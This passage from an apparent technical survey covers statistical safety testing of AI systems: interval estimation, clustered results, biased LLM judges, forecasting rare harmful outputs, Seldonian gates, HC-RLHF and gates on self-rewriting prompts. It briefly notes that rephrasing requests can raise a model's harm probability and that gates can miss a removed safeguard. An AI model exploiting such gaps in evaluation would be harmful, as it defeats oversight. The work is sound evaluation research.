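Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, reached a similar view from tests of 10 to 250 texts. The Wilson interval's coverage was lowest, at just under 90%, with 11 texts and a true performance of 95%. Anglin calls the exact interval's extra width a "modest cost" and considers the exact, Wilson and Agresti-Coull intervals all reasonable, but prefers Agresti-Coull for its simplicity. Using the wrong sample size may be a more common mistake. If 300 of 2,000 texts contain what a classifier is meant to find, the sample size for measuring how many of them it finds is 300.

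The Wald interval and the basic *bootstrap* perform badly in all three comparisons. The bootstrap resamples the observed results many times and takes the middle 95% of the resulting averages. After a perfect score, every resample is also perfect, so the bootstrap interval shrinks to a point, as the Wald interval does.

### Related questions and repeated runs

Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage. A model that misunderstands the passage may fail most of them, so ten questions on one passage provide less information than ten questions on ten passages. The *intra-class correlation* (ICC), written $\rho$, measures how alike the results within a cluster are, as the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. If each cluster has $B$ questions, clustering multiplies the variance of the average score by approximately

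$$1+\rho(B-1),$$

which statisticians call the *design effect*. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent questions that would be equally informative.

Suppose a test has 50 passages with ten questions each, and a model fails 50 of the 500 questions. If the tester ignores the clusters, the exact interval for the failure rate is 7.5% to 13.0%, and Wilson's is 7.7% to 12.9%. With an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 500 questions give as much information as 263 independent ones. Estimating the variation between passages from only 50 passages requires a further correction, which reduces this to 250. With 250 trials and the same 10% failure rate, Wilson's interval is 6.9% to 14.3%.

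The next table shows how quickly coverage falls if the tester uses Wilson's interval on these 500 questions without correction. The coverage figures are normal approximations.

| ICC | Design effect | Effective sample size | Coverage of the nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.45 | 345 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 263 | 84% |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 135 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 91 | 60% |

The exact interval is only slightly better, with about 86% coverage at an ICC of 0.1. Its guarantee assumes that the number of failures follows a binomial distribution, but the number varies more than that when failures are clustered. A tester who wants to keep the guarantee can use one randomly chosen question from each passage, provided the passages are a random sample. With five failures in the resulting 50 independent trials, the exact interval is 3.3% to 21.8%, two and a half times as wide as the corrected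 Wilson interval.

Anglin tested several corrections on simulated texts by 5 to 50 people, where a classifier was right 90% of the time on average and the ICC was about 0.11. With about 30 texts per person, the uncorrected Agresti-Coull interval covered the true value only about 65% of the time, close to the 66% that the design effect implies. With 20 people, using the effective sample size raised coverage to 93.0%, and also correcting for the small number of people raised it to 94.7%.

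Anglin also added one invented person with one success and one failure, then tried two bootstraps that resample whole people. The version that kept each person's texts fixed had 91.7% coverage, and the version that also resampled the texts had 94.7%. The second was too conservative when each person had written only about three texts.

Adding clusters reduces the margin of error much more than adding questions to existing clusters. In Anglin's calculations, 400 texts in clusters of ten give a margin of error of 4.3 percentage points, while 400 texts in clusters of 50 give 9.3. Intervals need no correction for clustering if the tester draws texts at random from the whole population, rather than choosing people first and then taking many texts from each. Anglin's uncorrected intervals had about 95% coverage in that case.

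Bowyer and colleagues ran a harsher test, in which half the simulated benchmarks had an ICC above 0.59. The CLT interval's coverage missed the nominal level, with or without a standard correction for clusters, and so did that of the uncorrected Wilson and exact intervals. Only a Bayesian interval that modelled the clusters had the right coverage. But the simulation generated its data from the same model that the Bayesian method assumed, so the test was close to a best case for that method. Anglin's corrected intervals are simpler and did well without that advantage, though only at a moderate ICC.

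Repeated runs create clusters too. If a tester puts 100 questions to a model five times each, the 500 results form 100 clusters of five. In the benchmarks that Arawjo ran five times per model, the median ICC per question was about 0.75. At that value the design effect is 4, so the 500 results are equivalent to 125 independent results. An interval that treats all 500 as independent is half as wide as it should be. Repeats show how much a model's answers vary from run to run but add little information about questions outside the test. Arawjo's toolkit includes intervals for repeated runs, but Arawjo leaves their validation to later work.

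These corrections require an estimate of the ICC, which cannot be calculated from a test with no failures. If the 299 trials of the gate described earlier came in 30 clusters that each passed or failed as a whole, a test with no failures would support a bound of about 9.5% instead of 1%. The tester would have to take the ICC from a similar system that sometimes failed, or design the test so that no two trials are related.

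### When the judge makes mistakes

Many evaluations use a second language model to judge the answers. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. If a system's true accuracy is 50%, its score will be 60%, with 45% coming from correct answers and 15% from wrong ones. If its true accuracy is 95%, its score will be 87%. Asking more questions narrows the error bars but doesn't remove this bias.

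Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated this judge on tests of 1,000 answers. The uncorrected 95% intervals almost never contained the true accuracy, except when it was close to a few particular values. An exact interval would also have failed, because it covers the rate at which the judge accepts answers, not the rate at which they are correct.

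A judge that overlooks failures is especially dangerous at a deployment gate. If it misses 30% of failures and never raises a false alarm, a system that fails 1% of the time appears to fail 0.7% of the time. The system's chance of passing the 299-trial gate rises from 5% to 12%.

The usual remedy is to have people label a random sample of the answers and use the labels to measure the judge's errors. Lee and colleagues use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. If $\hat p$ is the share of answers the judge accepts, $q_1$ the share of correct answers it accepts and $q_0$ the share of wrong answers it rejects, the corrected accuracy is

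$$\frac{\hat p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

In the example, a score of 60% becomes $(0.6-0.3)/0.6$, or 50%. The interval must also account for uncertainty in $q_0$ and $q_1$. With 200 human labels, coverage in the simulation was close to 95% at every true accuracy. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, the corrected intervals contained the true value 95% to 99% of the time and were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

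*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) instead takes the judge's average score on all the answers and adds the average difference between the human and judge scores on the labelled ones. A refinement, PPI++, gives the judge less weight when it is less accurate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares PPI++ with the Rogan-Gladen method on real judge data, using nominal 90% intervals. The PPI++ intervals had close to 90% coverage and were 27 to 30 points wide. The Rogan-Gladen intervals always covered the true value, but they were 76 to 96 points wide, which made them almost uninformative. They were probably so wide because the Rogan-Gladen formula divides by $q_0+q_1-1$, which is close to zero for a poor judge.

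The narrower intervals depend on the stronger assumption that the labelled answers contain the same share of correct answers as the test. If people label answers from a system with 50% accuracy, where the example judge scores 10 points too high, PPI would subtract 10 points from any later score. It would give 77% for a system with 95% accuracy, which the judge scores at 87%. The Rogan-Gladen formula gives 95%, because it requires only that $q_0$ and $q_1$ stay the same. Neither method works if the judge's error rates change, for instance because a new model writes longer answers that the judge rates more highly.

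Researchers often defend an uncorrected judge by reporting that it agrees well with people. Arawjo simulated comparisons between systems of equal quality and counted how often a biased judge produced a statistically significant difference. For five-point ratings, these false positives were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers call "almost perfect". This is probably because a consistent judge adds little noise, so even a small bias looks significant. For pass-or-fail marks, higher agreement reduced false positives, but the rate could still be about 37% at an agreement of 0.81. PPI corrections kept the false positive rate near 5%, as long as people labelled a random sample.

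The corrections don't always save much human work. If people label 50 of 1,000 answers and the squared correlation between judge and human is 0.4, adding the judge's marks makes those 50 labels as informative as about 81, according to a formula in Arawjo's paper. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena and found that none gave a more precise corrected estimate than the same number of human labels alone. A developer in that position could drop the judge and use an exact interval on the human labels, which would restore the guarantee to the extent that those labels are right.

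### Failures too rare to appear in the test

If a developer puts 1,000 queries to a model once each and sees no harmful answer, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the rate of harmful answers, so the model could still give 300 in the next 100,000 queries. The bound can't be much tighter, because it uses only whether each answer was harmful.

A language model's output is partly random, so a query that usually gets a refusal may occasionally get a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested several small models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for only 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 of its answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

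Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to forecast failures that a test hasn't yet produced. They first estimate, for each test query, the probability $p$ that it produces the harmful behavior, and convert it to a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, implies that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern:

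$$\log P(\text{score}>\psi) \approx a\psi+b.$$

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the probability on the left to $1/n$ then gives the score to expect from the riskiest of $n$ queries.

In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks $-\log p$ by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a harm probability of $10^{-6}$, and the riskiest of 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. In base 10, $-\log p$ has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, it falls to 2.67 for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and 1.78 for the riskiest of 100,000, which means harm probabilities of about 0.2% and 1.7%. Adding up the risk over all 100,000 queries gives roughly a 10% chance of at least one harmful answer. The zero-failure bound allowed 300 harmful answers, so the forecast is far more informative, but no proof supports it.

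Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on four Claude models, using up to 100,000 machine-written queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest harm probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did worse and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method.

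But the misses could be very large. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts also come without error bars, so a developer can't tell whether a given forecast is one of the large misses.

Like the zero-failure bound, the method assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as queries in use. It also assumes that the ten riskiest test queries show the pattern of the extreme tail. If a rare kind of query behaves differently and is absent from the test, the line will miss it. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, whereas a widely used model may receive billions of queries a day. Most of their experiments also measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which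 is easy to compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment that sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, their predictions of when the riskiest query's harm probability would exceed one half were correct 75% of the time.

Angell and colleagues later removed the need for a fixed sentence. They sample from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This technique, importance sampling, can estimate harm probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. It requires access to the model's weights and still relies on an automatic judge to recognise harm.

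They used these estimates to predict the worst-case risk on new queries. They took 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests, estimated the distribution of harm probabilities from a random 30%, and predicted how likely the other 70% were to include a query above various risk levels. The predictions closely matched the results. But this test was easier than Jones and colleagues'. The larger set was little more than twice the size of the smaller one, so the method hardly had to extrapolate. And with 25 rewordings per request, a random split puts versions of practically every request in both sets. The result shows that the estimates carry over to new wordings, but it provides little evidence about new requests.

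Rewording a request can also greatly change the risk of a harmful answer. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the probability rose from about one in a million to 19% in the riskiest of 25 ordinary paraphrases. The zero-failure bound and the tail forecast both assume a random sample of queries, so neither applies to a user who keeps rephrasing a request until the model complies.

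## Learning algorithms that return no solution unless a safety test is passed

The safety tests described so far check a finished system. A test can also be built into the learning algorithm, which then outputs a new model only if the model passes on data held back from training. Otherwise, the algorithm outputs "No Solution Found", and the user keeps using whatever they had before.

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, gave this idea a general form. The user supplies a measure of harm $g$, for which any value above zero is unacceptable, and a permitted error rate $\delta$. If $D$ is the data and $a(D)$ is the solution the algorithm returns, the algorithm must satisfy

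$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

Thomas and colleagues call such an algorithm *Seldonian*, after Hari Seldon from Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. The user needs to know how to recognise harm in the data, but not which solutions are harmful. For example, the user could count the days on which a patient's blood sugar fell dangerously low.

Their algorithms first split the data, using 20% to choose a candidate solution and 80% to test it. On the smaller part, they look for the most accurate solution that they predict will pass the test. This prediction is deliberately pessimistic, because a solution usually looks better on the data used to select it. They then use the larger part to compute an upper bound on the candidate's harm, and return the candidate only if the bound is within the tolerance.

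The proof depends on the split. If the algorithm tested a hundred harmful candidates on the same data, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passed could be close to 100%. If it tests only one harmful candidate, chosen without any knowledge of the test data, the chance stays at 5%.

### Two bounds and a third

The test needs an upper bound on an average. Suppose the $m$ test cases have harm scores with average $\bar Z$ and standard deviation $s$, and all possible scores lie within a range of width $b$. Hoeffding's inequality gives the first bound below, and Student's t distribution gives the second:

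$$\bar Z + b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}} \qquad\qquad \bar Z + \frac{s}{\sqrt m}\,t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$$

Here $t_{1-\delta,m-1}$ is a number from standard tables, about 1.65 for a large sample and $\delta$ = 5%. Hoeffding's bound holds for independent scores with any distribution inside the range. It assumes the worst-case spread, with half the scores at each end of the range, whatever the observed spread. The t bound uses the observed spread, but it is exact only if the average follows a normal distribution. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm that uses such an approximate bound *quasi-Seldonian*. Because its bound is approximate, the t version is a calibrated heuristic at best.

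There is also a guaranteed bound that takes the spread into account. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, use one that, for scores between 0 and 1, adds this margin to the average:

$$s\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(m-1)}$$

Suppose harm scores run from 0 to 1, the highest tolerated average is 0.05, and $\delta$ is 5%. A candidate's scores on 1,000 test cases average 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

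| Bound | Upper bound on average harm | Decision | Cases needed to pass, with the same average and spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.059 | No Solution Found | 1,665 |
| Guaranteed, using the spread | 0.037 | Return the candidate | about 490 |
| Student's t | 0.025 | Return the candidate | 32 |

The t bound needs about one-fiftieth as much data as Hoeffding's bound. But with only 32 cases, the distribution of the average may be far from normal, so the last figure in the table is the least trustworthy.

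### The résumé experiment

The main experiment in the 2017 paper uses simulated data to predict job applicants' aptitude from the quality of their résumés. Aptitude averages 1 in one group of applicants and −1 in the other, and résumé quality is aptitude plus random noise. Ordinary least squares under-predicts the first group's aptitude by a third of a point on average and over-predicts the second's by the same amount. More data doesn't help, because the line that minimises prediction error also produces this gap. Thomas and colleagues set a limit of 0.1 on the gap between the groups' average errors, with $\delta$ = 5%, and ran 2,000 trials.

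The Hoeffding version never returned a line that broke the limit, but it needed about 500,000 applicants to return a line in more than half of the trials. The t version needed about 1,500, and its line broke the limit in fewer than 5% of trials.

This result is weaker evidence for the heuristic than it looks, because the simulated prediction errors are exactly normally distributed, as the t bound assumes. The "approximate" bound therefore essentially has a valid proof in this experiment. Hoeffding's bound does not, because it assumes that errors have upper and lower limits, and normally distributed errors have neither.

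The comparison also overstates how much data a guarantee needs. In large samples, the guaranteed bound that uses the spread has a margin about 1.65 times that of the t bound, so it needs less than three times as much data for the same margin. Most of the 300-fold difference arises because Hoeffding's bound assumes the worst-case spread, which a guarantee doesn't require.

Thomas and colleagues also predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their entrance exams. Three standard methods favored men over women by 0.27 or 0.28 grade points. The t version, with a limit of 0.05, reduced the gap to 0.03, but its predictions were slightly less accurate. A Hoeffding version would have returned no solution, because if predictions can fall anywhere on the four-point scale, its margin alone would be more than 0.16, even with the whole dataset. The t version returned a solution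 in all 43,303 runs, but each run left out just one student, so the runs were almost identical and provide little evidence about the error rate.

Experiments that used fresh data for each run are more informative. In a simulation of type 1 diabetes, a standard learning algorithm often proposed insulin doses that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. A quasi-Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve on the patient's existing treatment with three to six months of data. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) tested a t-based gate on 100 random grid worlds, in which an agent must reach a goal while avoiding pits. With $\delta$ = 10%, the gate's failure rate stayed below 10% at every data size, from 10 to 2,000 recorded episodes.

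### When approximate bounds exceed their limit

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh studied the harder problem of judging a new decision rule, or *policy*, from records of an old one. They used importance sampling to reweight the old records to match the new policy. A few records can get very large weights, which gives the weighted outcomes a long upper tail.

To test their bounds on such data, they drew samples of 20 to 2,000 values from a skewed distribution and computed 95% lower bounds on its average, repeating this 100,000 times. The guaranteed bound was never wrong. The t bound was wrong less than 5% of the time in small samples, and its error rate rose towards 5% as the samples grew. A bootstrap bound that corrects for skewness was wrong about 5% of the time at all sample sizes.

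The three bounds also worked well as tests for approving new policies. In Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine must climb a hill, fewer than 0.6% of each bound's approvals were wrong. None were wrong in a grid world or in a digital marketing problem built from a large company's data, although the marketing results came from only ten runs. The bootstrap could find an improvement from as few as 50 recorded episodes, while the guaranteed bound needed 400 to 900 in Mountain Car.

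These results are less reassuring for a gate that limits harm. Thomas and colleagues computed lower bounds on performance, and a long upper tail makes a t lower bound too cautious. A limit on harm needs an upper bound, which the same tail makes too low more often than it should be. A sample that misses the rare large values has a low average and a small spread, and both lower the bound. By a standard approximation, a 95% t upper bound for the same skewed distribution is too low about 8% of the time with 20 values and 6% with 200.

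Those excesses are modest, but they become large when harm is rare and severe. Suppose a system causes serious harm in slightly more than 1% of cases and none in the rest, and the tolerance is 1%. With 100 test cases, there is a 37% chance of seeing no harm. The t bound is then zero, like the Wald and bootstrap intervals, and the system passes. Even with the 299 cases that an exact gate would use, the system passes the t gate if zero or one of them is harmful. This happens about 20% of the time, which is four times the permitted error rate.

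The guaranteed bounds don't have this problem, but they are looser than necessary here. After 299 cases without harm, Hoeffding's upper bound is 7.1% and the one that uses the spread is 2.9%, while the exact bound is 1.0%. The exact bound is therefore the obvious choice for pass-or-fail outcomes. The bound that uses the spread seems the better default for graded harm scores with a known maximum when a few cases could account for most of the harm. The t bound is reasonable for harms that are frequent and similar in size.

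More data eventually fixes skewness, but it doesn't fix a wrong model. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) proposes learning a simulator from the records and running the new policy in it many times, which needs much less data than importance sampling. But if the simulator can't represent the true environment, the estimates converge on the wrong value, and the interval narrows around it as data accumulates.

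### What "No Solution Found" costs

An algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" satisfies the Seldonian condition, so a low error rate is useful only when reported with how often the algorithm returns a solution.

The condition also limits harmful solutions as a share of all runs, not as a share of returned solutions. Suppose 1,000 teams run a Seldonian algorithm with $\delta$ = 5% on a problem where good solutions are hard to find. If 60 of them get a solution and 50 of those solutions are harmful, the algorithm still meets the condition, because 50 is 5% of 1,000, but five in six of the systems that reach users are harmful. A regulator who sees only the returned solutions can't infer from $\delta$ that 95% of them are safe.

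Returning no solution is safe only if whatever is used instead is safe. Thomas and colleagues recommend their framework mainly for problems where an existing method is already in use, such as a patient's current insulin dosing. They concede that the framework may not be viable where no such method exists and someone still has to decide.

Satija and colleagues' work on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows how hard it can be to judge a refusal. They used the records of 20,954 intensive-care patients, with the clinicians' own practice as the fallback. An algorithm that maximised survival alone recommended drugs to raise blood pressure in 562 of the 722 patient states where clinicians usually gave none. On a scale from −100 to 100, its estimated survival score was 98, against 65 for the clinicians. But that estimate came from the same records, which contain few examples of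 such aggressive treatment, and Satija and colleagues warn against treating it as evidence that the policy is ready for use. When they set the t-based gate to maximise survival without making rare treatments more common, the resulting score matched that of the clinicians' policy to two decimal places, so the gate had apparently fallen back on their practice. If the aggressive policy would have saved lives, this was a very harmful false refusal, but the records aren't enough to determine whether it would have.

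### A safety test for language models

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) add a Seldonian test to this process and call the result HC-RLHF. They train one model to score how helpful an answer is and another, the cost model, to score how harmful it is. They then train the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping a pessimistic estimate of its average harm score below a threshold. After training, they compute a t upper bound on the average harm score for held-out prompts and return the language model only if the bound is at or below zero.

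The method provably has at most a $\delta$ chance of returning an unsafe model, with $\delta$ set to 10%. In 30 test runs on a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, it never returned an unsafe one. If the runs were independent, zero failures would give a 95% upper bound of 9.5% on the failure rate, barely under the 10% limit. But the 30 training sets were random resamples of the same data, so even that bound is optimistic.

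Every candidate also passed the safety test, so Chittepu and colleagues would have gotten the same 30 results without it. The experiment is therefore evidence that the pessimistic training works, but not that the test can stop an unsafe model.

The proof assumes that the cost estimates follow a normal distribution. This is probably its smallest problem, since Chittepu and colleagues typically used 4,000 prompts for the test, and an average of 4,000 scores is usually close to normal. They also describe a version that uses Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't need normality but requires a known limit on the scores. The proof also assumes that users' prompts will resemble the test prompts, which is a larger concern. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that people may rephrase harmful requests to evade detection, and that harmful prompts may become more common after release.

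The most serious limitation is that "unsafe" here means a high average score from the cost model, which can differ from actual harm. One reason is how the cost model is trained. It is trained on pairs of answers to give the more harmful one a higher score, so only the difference between the scores matters. Adding 5 to every score would fit the training data equally well but could change which language models pass. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, included extra training terms that push the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it. Chittepu and colleagues dropped those terms, so nothing in the cost model's training ties their threshold of zero to a particular level of harm.

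Another weakness is that the test averages harm scores, which can be negative, so very harmless answers can offset harmful ones. If 90% of answers score −2 and 10% score +10, the average is −0.8 and the model can pass. A bound on the share of answers that human reviewers judge harmful would be closer to what a deployer needs, though it would require many human labels.

Some independent evidence suggests that the method reduces harm. When Chittepu and colleagues had a GPT-4 model compare answers to 100 new prompts, it rated HC-RLHF's answer less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46 cases and more harmful in 29, with 25 ties. However, this result is about average behavior and isn't covered by the 10% guarantee.

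### Approving one change after another

The limit of $\delta$ applies to one run of the algorithm, but many systems change repeatedly, and every approval is another chance of a mistake. The 2015 paper includes an algorithm that keeps collecting data and adopting new policies. The paper originally stated that the chance of ever approving a bad policy over $k$ rounds was at most $2\delta$. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to $k\delta$.

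With $\delta$ = 5%, the original statement limited the risk to 10% however long the algorithm ran. The corrected limit is 50% after ten rounds and 100% after twenty, at which point it guarantees nothing. The true risk may be lower, since $k\delta$ comes from adding up the risks of the separate rounds. If the rounds were independent, the limit after twenty would be 64%. Thomas left open whether this lower limit applies, because the rounds share training data.

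A developer can keep the total chance of error at 5% over twenty rounds by allowing only 0.25% in each. With Hoeffding's bound, this doubles the number of test cases needed per round for the same margin. The developer also needs fresh test data for each round, or some other protection against the bias from reusing data. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh reused old test data in their experiments, even though it had influenced which policies they tested later. They expected the bias to be small compared with how conservative the guaranteed bound is, and the low error rates support that. But the proof no longer covered even their guaranteed version once the first new policy was in use.

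Repeated approvals can do damage even if each one is correct. Suppose a safety test lets an update lower performance on any one kind of task by up to 5 percentage points, provided average performance improves. Ten updates that each improve the average could all pass and together lower performance on the same kind of task by 50 points.

*TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) analyses this problem in systems that improve themselves by rewriting their own prompts or instructions. Its rule accepts a rewrite if the average score rises by a set margin and no task category's score falls more than a tolerance $\eta$ below an *anchor*. The anchor can be the current version's score, the original version's score, or the best score so far in that category. If the anchor is the current version, a category can lose up to $k\eta$ over $k$ updates. Hamm and Zhang prove that if the anchor is the original version,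 no category falls more than $\eta + 2\varepsilon$ below its starting score, however many updates are made, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest estimation error.

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound $\varepsilon$, so a small $\varepsilon$ requires a lot of data. For six categories, 300 decisions and an overall confidence of 95%, a test with 100 items per category gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 25 percentage points. With $\eta$ at 5 points, a category could fall by 55 points without violating the guarantee. With 20,000 items per category, the permitted fall is about 8.5 points.

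Hamm and Zhang's simulations show the same trade-off. When they enforced all the conditions of their proofs, none of the 608,743 accepted edits lowered the true average. But the required margin was 10 to 20 standard errors, and with 100 items per category the rule accepted only one edit in 18,000 runs. They then tried a heuristic version with 100 items and a margin of one or two standard errors. When improvements in one category strongly conflicted with others, some category fell by more than 20 points in 20% to 58% of runs with gates anchored to the current version, but in fewer than 1% with gates anchored to the original or best score. Most of the protection therefore came from the choice of anchor, even without a guaranteed margin.

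They also let a small language model, Qwen3-4B, rewrite its own prompt for six kinds of reasoning task. In 13 of 30 runs without an anchor, the score on at least one kind of task fell by more than 20 points along the way. In one of these runs, the average score rose from 39% to 61% while geometry fell from 29% to 8%. Every such loss had been repaired by the end of the run, so a developer who tested only the final prompt would have missed all 13, but users would have had the worse versions in the meantime. No such losses occurred in 30 runs anchored to the original or best score. None occurred in 15 runs anchored to the current version either, probably because those runs accepted only about four edits each. The anchors slowed improvement. Scores rose by an average of 37 points with the original-score anchor and 34 with the best-score anchor, compared with 44 under a rule that accepted any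 apparent improvement.

Hamm and Zhang note that their guarantee covers only the categories someone thought to measure. An edit that removes one of two safeguards against the same failure may not change any score, in which case the gate would accept it.

### Moving only part of the way

A Seldonian algorithm either returns its candidate or returns nothing. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, instead blend a new policy with a known safe one and use data from the safe policy to decide how far to move. If $\pi_0$ is the safe policy and $\pi$ the new one, the blended policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to

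$$\min(\pi,\ \beta\,\pi_0).$$

The number $\beta$ limits how much more likely an action can become. Suppose the safe policy chooses actions A, B and C with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and the new policy chooses them with probabilities of 10%, 10% and 80%. With $\beta$ = 2, the blended policy chooses C 9% of the time. With $\beta$ = 10 it chooses C a third of the time, and with $\beta$ = 80 it is the same as the new policy.

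The method sets $\beta$ by starting from the safe policy and trying increasingly large values. For each value, it reweights the safe policy's past results to estimate the blended policy's risk, and adds an allowance for the worst possible outcome in the next case. It stops before the estimate exceeds the user's tolerance $\alpha$. If even a small step looks too risky, the system keeps the safe policy.

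The guarantee is weaker than a Seldonian one because it limits the average risk over all the datasets that might have been used to set $\beta$, whereas a Seldonian guarantee limits the chance of ending up with a policy whose risk exceeds the tolerance. A method that produced a policy with a 1% risk nine times out of ten and a 91% risk the tenth time would have an average risk of 10% and satisfy a tolerance of 10%. As with other conformal guarantees, a low average risk is little help to a user who has only one dataset.

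The proven limit is also somewhat higher than $\alpha$. If losses run from 0 to $B$, it is

$$\alpha + \max(\alpha,\,B-\alpha)\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ measures how much the chosen $\beta$ changes, in relative terms, when one data point replaces another. With $\alpha$ = 10%, $B$ = 1 and $\epsilon$ = 0.05, the limit is 14.5%. The proof also requires exact weights, which are too expensive to compute, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them. In practice, then, this method too is a heuristic modelled on a guarantee. It also assumes that the starting policy really is safe and that the situations the system meets don't change.

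In tests on three datasets, where a learner had to choose informative examples while avoiding forbidden ones, the method kept the violation rate at the 20% target while still improving the learner's predictions. In a harder test that imitates the design of biological molecules, a small language model proposed sequences, and without any control the infeasible share soon rose above 80%. When the tolerated share was set somewhat above 60%, the method found slightly better sequences than the uncontrolled model, probably because it wasted fewer attempts. An infeasible sequence only wastes an attempt, so this test shows that caution can speed up a search, but not how the method would perform where one violation could injure someone.

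## Prediction sets: guaranteed coverage against calibrated probabilities

The gates described so far apply to a whole system or policy. Once a system is in use, people also need to know how much to trust each answer. A model that reads chest scans can attach a probability to every diagnosis, or it can give a *prediction set*, a list of diagnoses meant to include the right one. Conformal prediction produces these sets with guaranteed coverage. Temperature scaling and ensembles, two common ways to improve a model's probabilities, come with no proof of coverage.

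### How split conformal prediction works

The most common version, split conformal prediction, needs a fixed, trained model and a calibration set of $n$ labelled cases that the model wasn't trained on. The user chooses a permitted error rate $\alpha$, such as 10% for sets with 90% coverage.

1. For each calibration case, compute a *nonconformity score*, which is high when the model found the true label implausible. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true label.
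2. Sort the scores and take the $k$-th smallest as the threshold $\hat q$, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ and the brackets mean rounding up. If $k$ is larger than $n$, the threshold is infinite.
3. For a new case, score every possible label and put all those with a score of at most $\hat q$ in the set.

Suppose the calibration set has nine patients with known diagnoses, and the model gave their true diagnoses probabilities of 95%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 45%, 30% and 10%. The scores run from 0.05 to 0.90. For 80% coverage, $k$ is 8 and the eighth smallest score is 0.70, so a new patient's set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 30%. For 90% coverage, $k$ is 9 and the minimum probability drops to 10%.

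| New patient | Pneumonia | Heart failure | Lung clot | Set for 80% coverage | Set for 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 10% | 5% | Pneumonia | Pneumonia, heart failure |
| B | 50% | 35% | 15% | Pneumonia, heart failure | All three |

For 95% coverage, $k$ would be 10, which is more than the number of calibration patients, so every set would have to include every diagnosis. Excluding any diagnosis at this coverage level requires at least 19 calibration patients.

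If the nine old patients and the new one are exchangeable, the new patient's score is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest, and whenever it is, the set contains the true diagnosis. In general, coverage is at least $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$.

If no scores are tied, coverage is exactly $k/(n+1)$, which exceeds the nominal level by less than $1/(n+1)$. With a thousand calibration cases, the excess is less than 0.1 percentage points. So this guaranteed method, unlike the Clopper-Pearson interval, is hardly conservative on average. The proof also doesn't require an accurate model, since a poor one gets the same coverage with larger sets.

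### What the guarantee leaves out

The conformal guarantee is an average over possible calibration samples. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu, 2026) warns that someone who asks for 90% coverage may get closer to 85% when the calibration set is small. Under the binomial distribution, the chance that a 90% method's true coverage is below 85% is about 11% with 50 calibration cases, 6% with 100, and practically zero with 1,000.

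A user who wants more protection can choose a higher threshold. With 100 calibration cases, the standard method uses the 91st smallest score as the threshold. Using the 96th instead makes it about 98% certain that true coverage is at least 90%. The calculation is the same as for an exact bound on a failure rate. The drawback is also the same, because the added caution makes the prediction sets larger.

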